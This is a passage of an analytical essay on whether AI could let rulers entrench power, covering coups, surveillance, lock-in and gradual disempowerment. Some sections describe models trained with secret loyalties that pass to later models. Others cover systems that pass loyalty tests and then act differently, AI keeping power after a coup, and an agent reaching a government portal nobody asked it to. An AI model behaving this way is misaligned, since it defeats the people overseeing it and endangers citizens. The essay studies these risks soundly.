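Some rulers escape their allies' control. In Svolik's account, only the threat of a revolt stops a dictator from taking his allies' power, and they can't be sure a revolt would succeed. Suppose a general loses 10 points with each power grab and would lose 100 in a failed revolt. If a revolt has a 20% chance of failing, he would lose 20 points on average by joining one, so he lets the first grab pass. That grab strengthens the ruler and raises the chance that a revolt fails to, say, 30%, so the general has even less reason to join one the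 next time.

A ruler whose allies can no longer remove him will probably lose power, if he ever does, to something they don't control. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising removed Gaddafi. Dictators have therefore prevented removal by their allies, the most common way to lose power, without any help from AI. An entrenched ruler would also have to keep death, invasion and uprisings from ending his rule.

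### The argument that AI closes the exits

The economist Bryan Caplan set out much of the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before modern AI existed. He thought totalitarian regimes had ended mainly because they lost wars or because new leaders lost faith in the system, and he asked whether technology or a world government could prevent both. The version that includes AI has four premises:

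1. Surveillance exposes plots before the plotters can act.
2. Machines replace the enforcers who might refuse an order.
3. An obedient AI system carries on enforcing the ruler's wishes after he dies.
4. No foreign state is both able and willing to overthrow him.

### Watching the people who could plot

A ruler who fears a coup has to watch only a few hundred people rather than a whole nation, which makes prediction easier, as it does when police watch only former protesters. If five of his 200 generals, ministers and security chiefs were plotting, about 70% of the people flagged by a 99% accurate system would be plotters. A language model could also read every message those 200 people send, a job the ruler once had to give to an officer who might have ambitions of his own.

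But somebody still has to run the system, and that person could turn against the ruler. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had run Tunisia's security services before he deposed the country's president in 1987. Automating the secret police would leave fewer officials in a position to do the same, though an engineer who maintains the software might be able to hide his own messages from it.

Surveillance may also provoke the coups it is supposed to prevent. Svolik argues that regular committees and formal rules help dictatorships last because they let allies see whether the ruler is keeping to their bargain. If only the ruler sees the surveillance data, he learns more about his allies without giving them any new way to check on him, and they may decide to attempt a coup while they still can.

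### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers, police and officials carry out a ruler's orders, and any of them can refuse. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson gives two reasons why machines would make refusal less of a problem for a ruler. An automated force needs fewer people, so the ruler has fewer to win over, and machines feel no shame. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where staff and legislators barricaded the doors. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" and he backed off. The soldiers didn't fire on anyone, and the legislators voted that night to end martial law.

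A ruler who needs fewer people can also be more selective about their loyalty. Suppose 2% of a security force of 100,000 would obey any order. Those 2,000 officers couldn't control a country on their own, but if each directed 50 armed machines, they would command as many machines as there had been officers. Each refusal would do more damage, however, because it would take 50 machines out of action instead of one officer.

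Today's police robots are far from replacing human officers. Some of the robots Tokson describes in China scan faces and follow a wanted person until human officers arrive, and others can knock a suspect down or fire a net. New York's robot dogs carry cameras and open doors. Armed drones are much more advanced, but to govern a city, a ruler also needs somebody to search flats, question people and guard prisoners.

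Machines that replace police still need electricity, spare parts and software updates. If 100,000 of them each required two hours of maintenance a week, the ruler would need 5,000 full-time technicians, who could strike just as riot police can mutiny. But he might find it easier to keep 5,000 well-paid technicians happy than 100,000 police officers. Imported chips could be a bigger problem, because he can't threaten or bribe a foreign factory's staff as easily.

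Developers can train a model to refuse orders, so Tokson goes too far in assuming that machines will do as they are told. The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon describes Claude refusing some military requests. But a dictator would look for a model without such training or have one built. Refusal would then depend on the few people who train the model, and he could watch them closely.

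Even a fully obedient force might not make a dictator's rule secure. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had far better technology than the insurgents and still couldn't pacify either country. A hostile population can cut power lines, sabotage factories and hide people the police are looking for, and no realistic number of robots could guard every pylon. A ruler therefore needs a good deal of willing cooperation, at least while he depends on his citizens' work. But unlike foreign troops, who can go home, a dictator may be fighting for his life, and he may be willing to drive out or kill everyone near a mine he wants to protect.

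### Orders that outlive the ruler

Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping undid much of Mao's economic system. An AI system doesn't age, so a ruler could tell one to go on enforcing his wishes after his death.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an AI-run institution could follow the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume that developers can build AI able to do essentially all the work people do, and can make it reliably pursue the goals they give it. Digital storage could then preserve a detailed set of goals, or the whole AI system, for an extremely long time. Copies of the system could check each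 other and restore any copy that had changed.

Error correction makes the storage part convincing. Suppose the system keeps three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. Once a year the system compares the copies and keeps the majority version. If the faults are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five.

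Keeping an order intact is easier than knowing what it means decades later. "Protect the party" doesn't specify which side the system should support if the party splits. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a ruler could also preserve the AI system that interprets the order, so that later versions could consult an unaltered copy. But if that copy misunderstood the ruler, he would no longer be around to correct it.

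A dictator would also have trouble checking this while alive, because he can't read a neural network's weights any better than a benefits auditor can, and a system that passes every loyalty test may act differently once he is dead. Capable systems already do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agent did when it got into the Australian Medicare portal. Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of the AI they build into their basic functions. It relies mainly on analogies, such as a strong state's inability to shield itself from a global market crash, and gives little evidence that this loss of control is happening.

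The ruler's generals would have good reason to switch the system off once he died. To prevent that, he would have to give it control of weapons and communications while he was still alive, and then he might not be able to switch it off himself. A ruler who has spent decades making sure nobody else can command the army may well refuse to take that risk.

### Rivals abroad

Foreign intervention accounts for only 5% of Svolik's cases, but foreign armies ended several of the worst regimes of the twentieth century, including Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Freer countries can also weaken a dictatorship without invading it. They take in its exiles, and their prosperity lets its officials see how much better off they could be. Caplan feared a world government partly because it would leave no such countries.

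A ruler who wanted to dominate the world would need a large and lasting lead in AI, because other states have it too. Their AI is less of an obstacle to entrenched rule in a single country, where the ruler only has to deter them from invading. North Korea's nuclear weapons probably already deter far richer and better-armed enemies. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the distant future by becoming entrenched in one powerful country.

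### Seizing power in a democracy

A democracy could also end up with an entrenched ruler if somebody used AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who attempts a coup needs help from many people, and that advanced AI could do those people's jobs. They identify three dangers.

AI systems may be openly loyal to one person. Suppose a president has the armed forces replace infantry units with machines that obey the commander-in-chief. He loses an election, declares an emergency and tells the machines to surround parliament. The supreme court rules against him within hours, but it relies on people to enforce its rulings, and the machines are guarding parliament.

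AI systems may also have a secret loyalty. A few engineers could train a model to serve their company's chief executive under certain conditions, and the army could then buy the model without knowing this. If that model helped build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on. The danger grows when the army, police and intelligence services all use the same model, because plotters would need to corrupt only one supplier.

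Finally, a small group may have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's. The head of an AI company could set thousands of copies of it to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy while rivals and officials had nothing comparable.

The argument has no close historical precedent, and it relies on AI systems more capable and more widely deployed in the armed forces than any today. Arming a military with loyal robots would take years of public spending, which would give a parliament time to object. Plotters would also have to trust the AI with enough power to overthrow a state, and it might keep that power. But the South Korean case shows that the troops' obedience matters most. Yoon had the legal authority to command them, and his plan failed partly because they held back.

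Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties, and preventing any single official from commanding too many military systems. Tokson wants human operators to direct police robots' use of deadly force in most situations. A rule against obeying illegal orders would be hard to apply, since people who attempt coups usually claim to be acting lawfully, and a machine might have to decide within minutes whether a declaration of martial law was valid.

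A successful coup wouldn't by itself entrench the new rulers. They could lose power in the same ways as other dictators, and Svolik suggests that leaders are more vulnerable early on, when they have less experience and a weaker hold on power. But rulers who had used machines to take power would have fewer human allies able to turn on them.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it lasts 1/*p* years on average.

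| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

A modest improvement in a ruler's security is far from enough to produce lock-in. If AI halved a regime's yearly chance of falling from 5% to 2.5%, the regime would have only an 8% chance of lasting a century. To make that 90%, AI would have to cut the yearly chance fiftyfold, from 5% to about 0.1%.

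Svolik's figures give a rough idea of how many ways of losing power a ruler would have to block. Suppose a regime has a 5% yearly chance of ending, divided among the five causes in the same proportions as his 303 cases. If AI prevented every coup by insiders and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would fall to 1.6% and the regime would have a 20% chance of lasting a century. Preventing uprisings and public pressure as well would raise that to 55%, and preventing assassinations too would raise it to 77%. These estimates are too favorable to the ruler because they leave out death from old age and the possibility that people who can't mount a coup will try something else. They are also based on how rulers fell, and insiders who remove a ruler often keep the regime.

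Uncertainty about how much AI will help a ruler makes a century of rule more likely than the average yearly risk of losing power would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes no difference, leaving the yearly risk at 5%, and a 10% chance that it cuts the risk to 0.1%. The average yearly risk is about 4.5%, and a constant risk of that size would give a 1% chance of lasting a century. The correct figure is nearly 10% (0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 90%), almost all of it from the unlikely case in which AI helps. Somebody who doubts that AI can entrench a ruler can therefore still reasonably worry about it, unless they are nearly certain that it can't.

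### What the published estimates cover

The profile by 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25% chance that somebody tries to use it for that
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3%. Doubling all three guesses gives 2.5%, and halving them gives 0.04%, so fairly small disagreements about each guess change the total a lot. 80,000 Hours revised the profile after feedback, and a reader of an earlier version quoted its figure as about 1 in 30,000. If the reader quoted it correctly, the estimate has since risen about ninetyfold. The third guess also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, so the total may leave out a dictator who entrenches himself in one country, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be the most likely case.

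80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, a newsletter promoting the profile, puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and says others have put it as high as 5%. The 5% appears to be Caplan's figure, which the profile quotes. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 5% is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. But they don't confirm each other, because they concern different events and both are personal guesses.

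Surveys are even less informative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues about how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of the respondents, 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The questions didn't cover how likely this was or whether such rule could become permanent, and machine learning researchers aren't necessarily experts on dictatorships.

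| Source | What the figure describes | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, profile | A ruler gains a decisive advantage and entrenches his rule | About a century | 0.3% |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government arises and lasts at least 1,000 years | Arises within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Researchers who think rulers' use of AI to control people deserves substantial or extreme concern | 30 years | 73% |

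Caplan's overall estimate of 5% depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. He puts the chance at 0.1% if their number doesn't fall during the thousand years, and at 25% if only one country is left. The 5% also means he gave a single world state at most about a 20% chance. If he is right, a world authority set up to control dangerous technology could itself become the greater danger. 80,000 Hours agrees that such an authority carries this risk but thinks the world may need one anyway, and isn't sure how to weigh one danger against the other.

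## States that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could lose their influence without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen as AI replaces people's participation step by step.

A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has good reason to pay for clinics and schools, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax and because its ministers fear a general strike. Suppose that over 30 years companies replace most of their staff with AI, and the government comes to depend on taxes from a few data-centre owners. No minister decides to abandon the public, but in each tight budget ministers put cheap electricity for the data centres ahead of the clinics, and each year fewer workers are left who could put pressure on them by striking.

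Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. It doesn't require plotters, as a coup does, or systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them, as an AI takeover does. It also goes further than ordinary inequality, in which a billionaire still needs drivers, nurses and engineers who can refuse to work for him. In the most extreme version of the argument, even the billionaire loses his influence, because any company or ministry that lets people overrule its AI falls behind rivals that don't. A milder version, in which owners and rulers keep their power and everyone else loses theirs, requires fewer assumptions.

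The argument has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Formal rights, such as the vote, won't make up for the loss.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce each other.
5. By the time most people object, they won't be able to reverse the process.

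### Why rulers share power

Being needed doesn't protect people by itself. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and treated them brutally. People are safer when they have leverage, meaning that they can refuse to cooperate and that refusing would hurt those who depend on them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, argues that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage. It brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, and governments came to rely on broad taxation and mass armies.

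If a government draws 70% of its revenue from people's work and a third of workers strike for a month, it loses about 1.9% of a year's revenue (0.7 × 1/3 × 1/12). If only 10% of its revenue comes from people's work, the same strike costs it less than 0.3%. The technicians who keep the data centres running could still do a lot of damage by striking, but there may be few enough of them for the government to buy off.

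Theories of democratisation offer some support for the first premise. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why elites gave other people the vote and found three main reasons. Economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution. Rulers needed large armies and offered political rights in return for military service, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Employers came to depend on educated workers. Von Knebel concludes that large-scale automation could weaken all three.

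The review's design favours this conclusion. Von Knebel left out revolutions and concentrated on reforms that rulers started or helped along. Rulers who choose to share power usually have something to gain from it. The link between wars and voting rights may also have other explanations. Germany, for example, gave women the vote in 1918, after defeat had brought down the monarchy.

### Oil and democracy

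Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income such as oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared many countries and proposed three ways oil could hold democracy back. The first, which is closest to the argument about AI, is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less from it. The second is that it can pay for stronger security forces. The third is that growth from oil may not produce the social changes, such as a more educated population, that tend to lead to democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each.

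Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Some lasting, hard-to-measure difference between countries might explain both why a country relies on oil and why it is a dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to block democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they counted only eight whose politics this wealth might have harmed.

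Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the period before the 1970s. Until 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate if only those producing over $500 per person count as oil countries.

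Andersen and Ross also found that Haber and Menaldo had misread the histories of the 53 countries. Most of these countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had democratized much more, so the gains didn't show that oil was harmless to democracy.

I think this evidence favours Ross for the period since 1980. But the finding mostly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen to democracies too. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning which found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. But von Knebel cites a finding that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. Losing influence doesn't necessarily make people poor.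 Gulf monarchies provide many services to citizens who can't vote them out, and von Knebel thinks that autocracies of this kind might be the most stable.

Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies took most of the profits, but it started to hold democracy back once governments had the money. This matters for AI because most countries don't have a leading AI developer, so the profits from replacing their workers may go abroad. Their governments would then lose taxes on wages without gaining a new source of income, and might need their remaining taxpayers more.

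*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The money could pay for pensions and schools. But a government that lived on this tax would depend on AI companies instead of workers, which would make it more like an oil state.

### How fast AI is replacing people

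Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon remove the need for people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations change how they work much more slowly than researchers invent AI methods. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

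AI's abilities have grown quickly since they wrote. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, from August 2025, at roughly three and a half hours. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

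Adoption has been slower. On the same Census question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, though adoption of new technology often speeds up before it levels off. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit.

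Software development, where AI has advanced furthest, also shows how steps other than coding can limit AI's effect on output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they could need far fewer people in 20 years without making mass redundancies.

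So far, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the speed of adoption better than their claims about human control. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company isn't typical, but the change would probably appear there first.

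Governments may remove human judgement even where it works. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI is fast, institutions will treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. HMRC did something similar without advanced AI when it postponed the payroll check that would have protected thousands of parents.

The most important disagreement is over whether AI can do the work of adopting AI. If agents can rewrite old software, redesign a company's procedures and train its staff, adoption may take much less than the 40 years that factories needed. If they can't, the second premise may still come true, but much later. Slow adoption wouldn't refute a theory about a gradual process, but it would give people more time to respond.

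### Voters without economic weight

A government can stop needing people's work without taking away their votes. Most pensioners don't work, and democratic governments treat them fairly well because so many of them vote. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973 and didn't restrict the vote afterwards. Citizens may never need to threaten a strike if they can elect a government that taxes AI companies and distributes the money.

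A legal right gives people little protection if nobody with power will defend it. Louisiana, where Black people made up nearly half of the population, had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 the state adopted a constitution with literacy and property tests, and by 1904 only about 1,300 Black voters were still registered. The US Constitution forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race throughout this period, but the federal government had stopped enforcing that ban.

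This case also weakens the first premise, because Louisiana's landowners badly needed Black workers and took away their votes anyway. Those workers couldn't safely refuse to work, since many were in debt to the landowners and faced violence if they organised. The case shows that a government can withdraw rights from people without leverage, but not that losing economic importance leads to losing rights. Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample because they live in countries that still depend on their children's work.

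Voters might also keep all their rights but be able to achieve less with them. Suppose AI companies pay 60% of a country's taxes. A party wins an election by promising to raise the companies' tax rate, and they threaten to serve their customers from abroad. The new government backs down, and so does the next one. Von Knebel cites a theory that the rich tolerate democracy more easily when they can move their wealth out of reach of high taxes. On that theory, democracy could survive in such a country partly because voters no longer have much power over the companies.

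### Reinforcement and resistance

The fourth premise is that influence lost in one area leads to losses in others. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference version of the argument, points out that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and that culture affects how people vote and spend. For example, an AI company might get rich by replacing workers and use some of the money to lobby for laws that make replacement easier. Its assistants might also become the main place where people read about those laws.

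People could lose some influence over culture before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a newspaper's reporters write twice as many articles with an assistant but gradually accept its suggestions about what matters. If the paper drives slower rivals out of business, the news people read will reflect less human judgement, even though every article has a person's name on it.

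These examples make reinforcement plausible, but the argument holds only if reinforcement is strong. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10, and each loss causes a further loss half its size. The losses add up to only 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). People would lose all 100 only if each loss caused another more than 90% as big. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that losses cause further losses, but nobody has measured how large the further losses are.

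*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs may also organise, strike and vote for restrictions, which would reduce the harm. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios use AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century.

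Handing decisions to AI can also increase people's influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another online essay, argues that an AI system that shares people's aims might serve them better than selfish or incompetent humans do. A tenant whose AI assistant finds an illegal clause in her lease gains power over her landlord. This benefit depends on whether the assistant serves her interests or those of the company that supplies it.

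### Whether people could win their influence back

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen as described because they leave out collective action and conflict. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this "social singularity" could change how companies develop AI or stop them from developing it. He also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. If he is right, a permanent loss of influence everywhere is much less likely than a loss in some countries. People do sometimes resist early, as when many American towns cancelled their number-plate cameras.

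Kulveit and colleagues' best reply also comes from the history of resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. British workers gained much more influence later, through unions and the vote, while employers still needed them. Resistance to AI may likewise have to succeed while people still have leverage.

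How much leverage citizens still have when they act depends on how quickly it declines. Suppose they need ten years to notice the problem and organise. They would still have about 71% of their leverage if it halves every 20 years, but only about 18% if it halves every four. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would therefore make the fifth premise less likely to hold, as well as delaying the second.

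People may also be slow to notice their loss of power, because gradual disempowerment may come from accumulated dependence instead of a single decisive incident (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, asks whether today's public is already too poorly informed to recognise the problem and coordinate a response. By the time people object, the government may have used AI to replace many of the enforcers who could have sided with them, and switching back may be expensive.

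Jedlička accepts part of this. He writes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, possibly for good, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee the same with AI. Lock-in is therefore possible, but this doesn't prove that gradual disempowerment leads to it. A country where strikes had mostly disappeared and wage tax revenue had halved could still elect a government that changed course. Anyone who calls that impossible has to explain what would stop the new government, and the explanation would probably involve an obedient security force or a threat from foreign rivals. In that case, gradual disempowerment would have ended in something much more like an ordinary seizure of power.

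### Signs that it is under way

Tax revenue is a good place to look for early evidence that a state needs its citizens less. In OECD countries, most of which are rich, personal income tax and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue on average, and most of that comes from wages. Corporate income tax provides about 12%. If the share from personal income tax and social security contributions fell to 30% while total revenue held up, governments would clearly depend less on people's work. Consumption taxes complicate the measure because pensioners, workers and investors all pay them.

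*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests asking who owns the productive assets, how hard it is for citizens to organise, and how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force. The outcomes of strikes would help answer these questions. If dockworkers walk out for a month and the port keeps running, they have lost leverage, regardless of their legal right to strike.

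To find out whether a government still serves its people, which none of these measures shows, observers would have to count how often voters get their way when most of them want something the owners of AI oppose, such as higher taxes on data centres. A country where wage taxes shrink while voters keep winning such disputes may be turning into something like Norway. If voters start to lose nearly all of them, and governments also postpone elections or ignore court rulings, there will be much better evidence for the argument than there is now.
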